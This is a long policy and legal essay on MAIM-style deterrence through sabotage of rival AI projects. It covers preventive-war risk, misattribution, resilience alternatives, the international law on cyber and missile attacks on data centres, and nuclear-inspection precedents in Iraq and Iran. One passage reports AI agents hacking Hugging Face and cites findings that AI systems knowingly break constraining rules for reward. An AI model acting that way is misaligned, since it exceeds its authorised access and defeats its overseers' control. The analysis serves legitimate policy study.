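Political scientists studied the motive for preventive war long before AI. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy argues that it arises when leaders see their military power declining relative to a rising adversary's and fear the consequences. Levy argues that it depends on factors such as how fast they expect to decline, how far behind they expect to fall and how likely they think a later war is.

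Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in RAND's version of their study:

- The expected shift in the balance of power. A large, sudden and lasting shift creates the most pressure to attack.
- The effectiveness of the available ways to prevent it.
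- The costs of those ways.
- Whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes the fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger, even if it never starts a war.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a preventive attack is more likely to be aimed at preserving a monopoly on AGI than at preventing one. RAND's version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

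The second finding is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the trailing state to restrain the leader. An attack to preserve a monopoly would come from the leader, against a rival about to catch up. One possible reason for the finding is that a state with AGI could attack more effectively and might have less to fear from retaliation. If the finding is right, the trailing state's threat against the leader is less credible than the leader's threat against everyone else, and sabotage could protect the kind of dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

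Players in a strategy game about the AI race have behaved more as MAIM predicts. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Players don't have to live through the war that follows, so the game is probably better evidence of the temptation to attack than of how often a real government would do so.

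The size of the shift in power would depend partly on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and so strike them with less fear of retaliation. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence was behind them. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind keeps its most important protection and has less reason to risk an attack. It might still attack because it feared that countermeasures would fail. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

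RAND's study finds that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark concludes that telling politicians how powerful AI may become could itself make war more likely, although few people would want to keep them ignorant.

RAND observed a similar effect in an exercise about an American response to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. Officials would also use those procedures to check the intelligence and consider what the other side might do next.

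MAIM depends on leaders taking superintelligence seriously, because a government that doesn't will not risk war to stop it. Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers still dismiss the idea as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war but also leads states to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over research that seems harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI.

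Several of MAIM's recommendations would also make an attack more tempting according to the study's other variables. Exposed data centres make sabotage more effective, and remote sites mean that it would harm fewer people. RAND instead recommends spreading the work over many protected data centres with spare capacity, so that an attacker could not stop it by destroying a few essential sites. A supporter of MAIM can answer that an attack is unnecessary if the threat makes the other state back down. But if that state does not back down, its exposed data centres make an attack more tempting.

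### Blaming the wrong attacker

A saboteur's identity determines who suffers the retaliation, even if it doesn't affect the damage. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could copy another country's communication patterns, coding styles and methods of operation. A state that wanted to avoid punishment could leave evidence pointing to someone else.

Suppose American investigators initially think that China and Russia are equally likely to have ruined a training run. They then find code in a Chinese style, which appears in 80 percent of Chinese attacks and 10 percent of Russian ones. The probability that China was responsible rises to 89 percent. If AI allowed Russia to imitate the style in 80 percent of its own attacks, the same evidence would leave the probability at 50 percent. Investigators who had not noticed the change would still be 89 percent confident that China was responsible.

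Russia has a plausible motive to sabotage one rival's AI project and make another rival look responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Making one rival blame the other would take far fewer resources than war. It could damage the American project and lead the United States to retaliate against the Chinese one, and an agreement between those two countries on an escalation ladder would not bind Russia.

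An attack might also have no government behind it. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney raised the possibility of attacks by AI systems with no clear operator, which was then mostly hypothetical. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR published separate reports on an incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite these reports, and one from the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so brings a reward.

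If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory in this way, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it. The developer's records might be the best evidence, but the US government might not want to hand them over. A government could also disguise deliberate sabotage as an accident by an AI system, and each real accident would make that excuse more believable.

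*Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants acted as the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. MAIM would make it harder to establish responsibility, because governments would know that their rivals had both a policy of sabotage and a reason to hide it.

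### Resilience and mutual pledges

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, under which states would protect their AI projects from one another instead of keeping them exposed. It has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. They could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
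- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as it could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, partly so that it could recognise a loss of control and trace attacks.
- **Continued investment.** It would keep up in AI, since a country that fell decisively behind might act out of desperation.
- **Resilience.** It would hide, disperse, harden and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through disruption.

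Mazarr's main proposal is resilience, which the paper compares to a secure second strike. If a state could absorb an attack and retaliate by many different means, its rival would have little hope of attacking with impunity. Mazarr doesn't expect the promises to achieve much alone, because the two countries trust each other too little, but thinks they could be a basis for further measures.

Each country would try to learn everything about the other's AI projects while hiding its own. The better a country hid its projects, the less its rival could rely on the knowledge that is supposed to reassure it.

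The proposal also rests on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. Evidence from Anthropic supports only part of this. The company's progress roughly doubled in speed through many small steps, as Mazarr would predict, but this happened within about a year, which is fast for governments that need to build new defences. Mazarr accepts that crossing a single profound threshold could change the calculation.

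Loss of control is a harder problem for Resilient Equilibrium. If Chinese intelligence saw an American company losing control of a dangerous system, a promise not to pre-empt would require China to leave it alone. Mazarr expects a series of separate harms, such as attacks on infrastructure, and a well-prepared society could recover from many of these. Preparation would help much less against a superintelligence that nobody could stop, which is one of the two dangers that led Hendrycks and colleagues to propose sabotage.

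Frelinger and Mueller offer a second alternative, AGI Rideout, which also draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Under their proposal, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to preserve as many options as possible for afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

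A government could begin AGI Rideout alone, while Mazarr's pledges require a Chinese partner. A rival might still mistake the government's new defences for preparations to race. The study of preventive attack also favours resilience, but its agreement with these two proposals is weaker support than it seems, because all three come from RAND and Mazarr and Mueller had already written a critique of MAIM together.

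Both alternatives would reduce the danger of war over sabotage by giving up the attempt to stop dangerous projects by force. This would appeal to people who think war is the most likely catastrophe, but those who think a catastrophe from superintelligence is more likely would lose the main benefit of MAIM and need another way to slow the race.

### Official positions

No government appears to have declared a policy of deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China seems to think in MAIM's terms yet. American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts do not see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

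Reports in September 2026 that an Obama official wanted to bomb Chinese data centres are based on Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*. Stokes served in the Obama administration but now works at CNAS, and the report is not a statement of US policy. The headline of the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, also makes the report sound like a plan to attack. According to Mark, Stokes called for the United States to prepare options, up to military strikes, in case China reaches AGI first. The passages Mark quotes discuss what a "laggard state" could do.

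Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that people saw AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that such norms would change as governments understood the stakes. Iran has since struck data centres, and Americans now discuss them as likely targets. AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate* reports that Jason Rathje, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI company, cited the Iranian attacks as a warning about data centres in general. But Iran attacked countries without nuclear weapons during an open war, so its strikes do little to make a peacetime attack on China or the United States seem acceptable.

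Governments may be preparing such attacks without announcing them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that military cyber commands need little justification to develop ways of disrupting a rival's data centres, since that is part of their ordinary work. Those preparations could be useful in a war, but if a government hadn't declared what would lead it to use them, a rival that discovered them would have to guess.

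## Whether sabotage is lawful without the Security Council

A government might break international law just by announcing what would make it attack a rival's AI project. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against one another.

The Charter allows force without the target's consent in two situations. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace. Such a threat can exist long before any attack, so the Council could in principle approve a strike on a data centre because of what its owners might do later. Preventive force can therefore be lawful only with the Council's approval, which any permanent member can veto.

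### When a threat is unlawful

The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, held in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that declaring a readiness to carry out an illegal attack is itself illegal. One of its examples was a threat of force meant to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". Advisory opinions don't bind governments, but the Court noted that no state, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, had argued that it could lawfully threaten illegal force.

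A state's warning that it will bomb a rival's data centre if the rival starts an intelligence recursion is very close to the Court's example. Nuclear deterrence is easier to defend, because a nuclear power can describe its threat as a promise to defend itself if attacked. But under MAIM, research alone could trigger sabotage.

The Court also distinguished possessing weapons from threatening to use them. Possession suggests readiness, but whether it amounts to an unlawful threat depends on the use the state intends. A cyber command's quiet preparations to disable foreign data centres are therefore probably easier to defend legally than a government's published conditions for doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their escalation ladders clear in advance, but a published ladder that includes missile strikes is an explicit threat of force. If governments published only the milder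 steps, their rivals would have to guess at the rest.

### Whether a bid for dominance is an act of war

Rehman and colleagues, RAND critics of MAIM, object that threats to sabotage AI development are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the coercive party is the state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence, and that its pursuit can be considered an act of war. They consider a threat of sabotage proportionate because such a state might become able to defeat nuclear deterrence, which would leave its rivals with no defence. They also predict that norms will change, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

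"Act of war" is not a test in the Charter, however. To justify sabotage as self-defence, a state would have to show that its rival's project was an armed attack or, on the wider reading that many governments accept, an imminent one. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who teach law at American universities, found it extremely unlikely that Chinese AI research would qualify. They were writing in early 2024 about that research in general, and a project that seemed about to disable a rival's nuclear weapons would be a harder case.

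Even then, the attack would have to be imminent. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Under that test, the need to act must be so urgent that it leaves no alternative and no time to deliberate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. That would weaken their legal case for sabotage, because rivals would have time to go to the Security Council.

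Some lawyers prefer a looser test, which lets a state act at its last chance to prevent an attack. That would suit AI better, since a rival might be able to stop a project now but not a few months later. But the test still requires that someone intends to attack, and a company's plan to automate its research is poor evidence of that, even if success would enable its government to attack.

The argument would also justify strikes by either side. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If such plans amounted to an armed attack, China could lawfully strike American companies now, and the United States could strike any Chinese company with similar plans. Both governments could claim self-defence, and there would be no legal way to tell which was the aggressor.

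Another part of the Court's 1996 opinion might help supporters of MAIM somewhat. The judges, who split 7–7 on the main question (Reinicke 2025), could not decide whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake. A state facing permanent domination could argue that its survival is at stake too. But the Court was considering which weapons a state may use in self-defence, and did not hold that a danger to survival can justify self-defence without an armed attack.

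As Hendrycks and Khoja say, norms can change if states openly claim a new right and others accept it. But the Security Council condemned the best-known precedent, Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

The RAND objection doesn't settle the legal question either. Bans on chip exports are also unilateral and coercive, and states generally consider them lawful. Whether coercion is lawful depends partly on the method, so different kinds of sabotage need to be assessed separately.

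### Three kinds of sabotage

| Sabotage | Is it force? | Is it an armed attack on the target? | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyber operation that slows a training run | Probably not | No, if it causes no physical damage | Whether it violates sovereignty or the ban on intervention |
| Cyberattack that destroys equipment | Probably | Probably, if the damage is serious | How much damage is enough, and whether lost data counts |
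| Missile strike on a data centre | Yes | Almost certainly | Whether self-defence could justify it |

A state that destroyed equipment by cyberattack or missile would normally have to claim self-defence, so it would have to argue that the AI project was an armed attack or about to become one. A covert operation that only slowed a training run might not need that justification.

Corn and Jensen think that corrupting an AI project's training data is unlikely to count as a use of force. It could still violate the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other has the right to decide for itself. They argue that this depends on the saboteur's aim. An operation meant to dictate China's actions might be coercive, while a carefully limited one might not break any rule.

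This distinction makes deterrence harder to justify legally. A state may be acting lawfully if it secretly corrupts a rival's training run to gain time, but it comes much closer to coercion if it corrupts the run as a warning meant to change the rival's policy.

Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without coercing anyone. France has said it can, while the United Kingdom has denied that any such separate rule exists. Under France's view, even the secret operation would probably be unlawful.

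Lawyers assessing attacks that destroy equipment often turn to the Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding study by a group of experts. It compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of conventional weapons. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) reports that the experts considered force that injures or kills people, or damages or destroys property, enough for an armed attack. By that standard, a state whose rival burned out thousands of its chips could respond with force. Hendrycks and colleagues list making chips fail more often as covert sabotage, but it also damages property. A government could therefore commit an armed attack while believing it was still low on the escalation ladder.

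Under the manual's second edition, directness is a key factor in deciding whether an operation counts as force (International Law Blog, 2026). Malware that makes chips overheat damages them directly. If an attack on a power station made a data centre's cooling fail and the chips then overheated, the saboteur could argue that the link between the attack and the damage was too remote.

Lawyers agree that the Charter applies to cyberattacks, but Hines writes in *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks* that there is no consensus on how Articles 2(4) and 51 apply. The uncertainty is greatest when an attack causes no physical damage. Deleting every copy of a frontier model might not count as force, even though it could cost the developer far more than the destruction of a rack of chips. Governments have done little to clarify the law. Many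 lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, but Corn and Jensen reported in 2024 that no state had asserted this.

A state that justified an attack as self-defence under Article 51 would also have to report it to the Security Council immediately, so it could not keep the attack secret.

A missile strike on a data centre is plainly a use of force. The target state could respond with necessary and proportionate force, and its allies could join in. The saboteur would have to show that its strike was necessary, which would be difficult if a cyberattack could have stopped the training run.

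If the two states were already at war, the attacker would still need to show that the data centre was a military target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military before striking it. The military advantage they expect cannot be vague or speculative, and if they lack the information to decide, they must treat the site as civilian. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) applies these rules to the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf and finds that the public record does not establish that the sites supported military work.

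A commercial training run would be a doubtful target under these rules, because the danger comes from a model that does not exist yet. The attacker could argue that the owner intended the site for military use, which also counts, but would need evidence. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of the same principles as customary law. The staff's status is also uncertain. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether people who run a data centre with both civilian and military uses could lose their civilian protection.

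### Countermeasures

A state that wants to slow a rival's AI project without force can start with measures that break no legal obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. The United Nations commentary on state responsibility lists embargoes and the withdrawal of aid as examples. Refusing to sell chips would usually qualify, unless a trade agreement forbade it.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful. Chatham House (2024), a British policy institute, explains that a state injured by another's breach of international law may take them to make the other state stop or repair the breach, but not to punish it. A cyber operation that would otherwise violate the target's sovereignty could therefore be lawful as a countermeasure.

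The conditions for countermeasures appear in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The injured state must call on the other state to comply, give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases it may skip the notice and the offer. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and it may not threaten or use force. It must lift the countermeasures once the other state complies.

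The need for an earlier breach rules out most countermeasures against AI projects today, since no treaty forbids frontier development. A state could point to some other breach, such as the theft of its companies' models, if it could show that the theft violated international law. But it could then act only to end the theft, and could not use it as a pretext for stopping the rival's research.

Notice is also hard to combine with sabotage, because a developer that expected an attack could save more copies of its model and search its systems for intruders. But the United States might not accept the notice requirement. According to Chatham House, the United States told the Commission that the conditions beyond necessity and proportionality were "far from clear" and lacked support in customary law.

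If an AI project were out of its developer's control, the danger would not come from a government's breach, so the legal argument would be different. Under the draft articles, a plea of necessity excuses some unlawful acts if they are the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker outside its territorial waters, to burn the oil that threatened its coast, and the Commission later cited the case. A government might plead necessity for corrupting a training run that its rival could no longer stop. But necessity does not excuse a breach of the basic ban on aggressive force, and the plea fails if the act would seriously harm an essential interest of the target.

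### What a treaty and a finding would change

Suppose the United States, China and other states agree to limit training runs, and inspectors find that a Chinese run has exceeded the limit. The run, lawful before the agreement, now breaches it. The United States could demand that China stop the run and, if China refused, corrupt it as a countermeasure. The other parties could probably do the same. Under the draft articles, a breach injures every other party to a treaty if it radically changes the position of them all, and the standard example is a breach of a disarmament treaty.

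A missile strike or a cyberattack destructive enough to count as force would remain unlawful, because a breach of a treaty is not an armed attack. The treaty would therefore provide a legal basis mainly for the sabotage that delays a project least. The response easiest to defend as proportionate would be for the United States to exceed the same limit, but this would restart the race.

A state may take countermeasures on its own assessment, without an agency's finding, but it bears the risk of being wrong. If China had kept within the limit, the American operation would be the breach, and China could take countermeasures against it. An agency's finding reduces that risk by giving the accusing state evidence that it did not produce. The finding cannot authorise force, although the Security Council could use it to conclude that a threat to the peace exists.

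A treaty could include its parties' consent to sabotage, as the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does, but that consent would not bind states outside the treaty.

### Judging one's own case

A state that sabotages a rival on its own authority decides whether the rival's project is dangerous and also benefits from the delay. If the United States disabled a Chinese training run, American AI companies would gain time and customers. The US government might sincerely fear a loss of control over the AI, but other governments would struggle to tell that fear from commercial interest, especially if it kept its evidence secret.

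Because of this loss of trust, allies may refuse to share intelligence or open their bases for an attack they consider unlawful. The target has a better claim to their sympathy and, if the sabotage was an armed attack, a right to their military help. The target's government can also cite the saboteur's reasoning if it later wants to attack someone else's project. To prevent this, the United Nations Charter requires states to seek a peaceful settlement first, through means such as negotiation and "enquiry", or fact-finding.

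Because of the veto, the Security Council isn't an impartial judge. A state that acts after a veto blocks approval therefore loses less legitimacy than one that never asks for it. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation, and an independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. But the Council had already found a threat to peace in the region, and NATO had nineteen members. A single state relying on secret intelligence about a training run would have neither advantage.

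## Sabotage alongside nuclear inspectors in Iraq and Iran

Iraq and Iran are the main evidence on whether states can use force against a programme that an international agency is also inspecting. Both joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, and foreign governments bombed nuclear facilities in both countries while the IAEA was responsible for inspecting them.

### The raid on Osirak

In the late 1970s, France began building a research reactor for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, which the French called Osirak. Its fuel was highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs, and the reactor could in principle have produced plutonium. IAEA inspectors visited in January 1981 and found no material missing. On 7 June, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

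Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq meant to make bombs and that inspections would not stop it. Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector, resigned and told the US Senate that safeguards at Tuwaitha were inadequate. The agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, answered that Israel had attacked the safeguards system as well as the reactor.

The Security Council agreed with Eklund. On 19 June it unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards regime. The Council also told Israel not to carry out or threaten such attacks again, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. But it imposed no penalty, and Israel has never opened its main reactor, at Dimona.

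The IAEA's General Conference cut off technical aid to Israel. In resolutions of 1985 and 1990, it also declared that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, or threat of one, violates international law.

### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and defenders of the raid give it much of the credit. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than building on what France had supplied. Israel's fears also had some basis. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) uses captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam Hussein hoped nuclear weapons would let Iraq fight a long conventional war against Israel.

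By contrast, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 raid led Saddam to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. In this account, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb before the raid but had no organised weapons programme. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical path, but finds that Iraq was close to a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

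Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who defected, told CNN that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion after the raid. Hamza is an unreliable source, because he also wrongly claimed before the 2003 invasion that Iraq was close to a bomb. But inspectors confirmed in the 1990s that Iraq had run a large secret programme.

The dispute depends largely on what would have happened at Osirak if Israel had not bombed it. French technicians were due to work there for years, so Iraq would have had to make plutonium without their noticing, or expel them. If the technicians and inspectors would have caught Iraq making plutonium, the raid led Iraq to replace a closely monitored reactor with an unmonitored programme. If Iraq would have expelled them once it was ready, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years.

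After the raid, Iraq let IAEA inspectors keep visiting Tuwaitha through the 1980s. They checked the material that Iraq had declared and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment elsewhere on the site, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

The raid also left the reactor fuel intact. After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash programme to extract enriched uranium from its French and Soviet fuel and build one bomb before inspectors discovered that the fuel was gone. The 1991 Gulf War ended the attempt.

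Force succeeded more clearly in 2007, when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor. Syria had never declared the reactor, so inspectors had no access to lose, and no evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt it. But Syria cleared the site before allowing the IAEA a single visit in 2008, so the agency struggled to establish what the building had been.

### Inspections under threat of force

Inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq after the 1991 war. Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and surrender its most dangerous weapons programmes, and kept sanctions in place until it did. The IAEA took charge of nuclear inspections. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and helped the IAEA choose which sites to inspect.

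Bombing during the Gulf War missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had listed two nuclear targets when the air campaign began. Inspectors later found more than twenty sites.

Iraq did not cooperate willingly. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. After protests from the Security Council and American threats to resume bombing, Iraq admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium in secret. In September, Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days, trying to take back documents about the bomb programme, but the inspectors got most of the documents out.

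In January 1993, Iraq stopped UN aircraft from flying inspectors into the country. The United States, Britain and France bombed Iraqi targets, partly in response, and within a week Iraq allowed the flights again. By then, inspectors had supervised the destruction of most of Iraq's nuclear weapons facilities.

Threats worked in these cases because Iraq could end them by doing something specific, such as admitting a team or permitting a flight. Iraq had also just lost a war, and the five permanent members of the Security Council wanted broadly the same thing. Even under threat, Iraq did not disclose the crash programme until 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law, who had overseen weapons development, defected to Jordan.

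### The spying affair

UNSCOM relied on governments for much of its information. The United States flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq on its behalf, and member states lent it inspectors. When Iraqi security units began moving documents ahead of inspections, UNSCOM teams brought in eavesdropping equipment to learn how the concealment worked. They needed American, British and Israeli intelligence services to make sense of the recordings.

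In early 1999, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had also used the inspections for its own spying. According to the *Post*, American intelligence had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, without telling UNSCOM, to intercept Iraqi military communications. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and much of the accusation turned out to be true.

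UNSCOM had already left Iraq by then. In November 1998, American aircraft were on their way to bomb the country when Iraq agreed to resume cooperating with the inspectors, and President Clinton called them back. On 15 December, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not kept its promise. The inspectors left the next day, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security organisations whose methods UNSCOM had been studying.

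Iraq never readmitted UNSCOM. For nearly four years, the only nuclear inspections were brief IAEA checks on the declared uranium left at Tuwaitha. The spying gave Iraq a grievance that other governments could support, though Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991 and had other reasons for shutting them out. When the Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, it made the new body's inspectors UN employees instead of employees of their home governments.

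Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 because the United States was preparing to invade. By March 2003, the IAEA had told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States did not believe this finding and invaded. American investigators later confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991. Any state in Iraq's position now has reason to doubt that admitting inspectors will prevent an attack.

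### How sabotage affected inspections in Iran before 2025

Iran went on admitting inspectors after Stuxnet, but later covert attacks led it to restrict the IAEA's access. In December 2020, days after assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law to cut back inspections unless other countries lifted sanctions. Since February 2021, the agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared.

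In June 2021, an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs had used the cameras to plan the attack, and Iran did not let the agency replace them until December.

### The finding of June 2025

The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Most of the case concerned past activity. The Board's resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cites Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency had concluded that the traces came from a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

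The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a weapon. Before the attacks, the agency had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, according to Daily Sabah's *UN watchdog urges Iran to allow overdue uranium verification*. The Board postponed its report to the Security Council and expressed support for the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

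Iran responded by announcing another enrichment site and better centrifuges for its Fordow plant, DW reported. The same day, it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The inspectors have still not seen the plant or learned exactly where it is.

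The evidence suggests that the finding played a smaller part in the attack than the timing makes it seem. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, and President Trump's sixty-day deadline for Iran to reach a deal ran out the week of the attack. The finding helped Israel justify an attack it had planned for other reasons, although the Board had asked for diplomacy.

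In Iraq in December 1998, inspection and attack were much more closely connected. The United States had called off its November attack on the condition that Iraq cooperate, and Butler's report was the test of whether it had. When a report can trigger an attack, inspectors come under pressure from both sides, because a few words may decide whether a war starts. If a government only wants a pretext, the wording matters much less, since almost any critical report will do.

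Board members have so far kept voting against Iran, which is weak evidence that they do not think their votes are helping to start wars. The Board passed its later resolutions in June and September 2026 with 21 and 23 votes in favour, and abstentions fell from eleven to eight. The evidence is weak because some of the Board's members change every year and Iran's cooperation was getting worse.

### From the first strikes to the second war

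Israel attacked Iran between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities there on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Inspections therefore ended before Iran banned them.

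The ban followed on 2 July, when Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. According to an IAEA (2025) report, the suspension was to last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The agency maintained that Iran could not suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

Inspectors soon regained some access, returning to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. On 9 September, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones.

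Iran had a strong reason to sign, because UN sanctions were about to return. The Security Council had lifted them after the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment, but had included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would restore the sanctions rather than block them.

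Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, with nine against, according to the United Nations record. A week later, a proposal for a six-month extension, backed by China and Russia, failed by the same margin. Snapback restored the sanctions on 28 September without the consent of Russia and China, but it cannot make them enforce the sanctions. Both countries refuse to recognise the restored sanctions. In the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, a transcript of a later meeting, China's representative says that the resolution behind the procedure expired on 18 October 2025.

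In October and November, inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities. On 20 November, the Board passed a resolution demanding full cooperation and information about the uranium stockpile. Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*), but did not end inspections altogether. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but had not entered any of the bombed ones.

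On 2 February, Iran told the agency that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. Grossi replied that Iran could not make its obligations conditional on the threats ending. He attended American–Iranian negotiations on 17 and 26 February, and technical talks were due to start in Vienna the following week.

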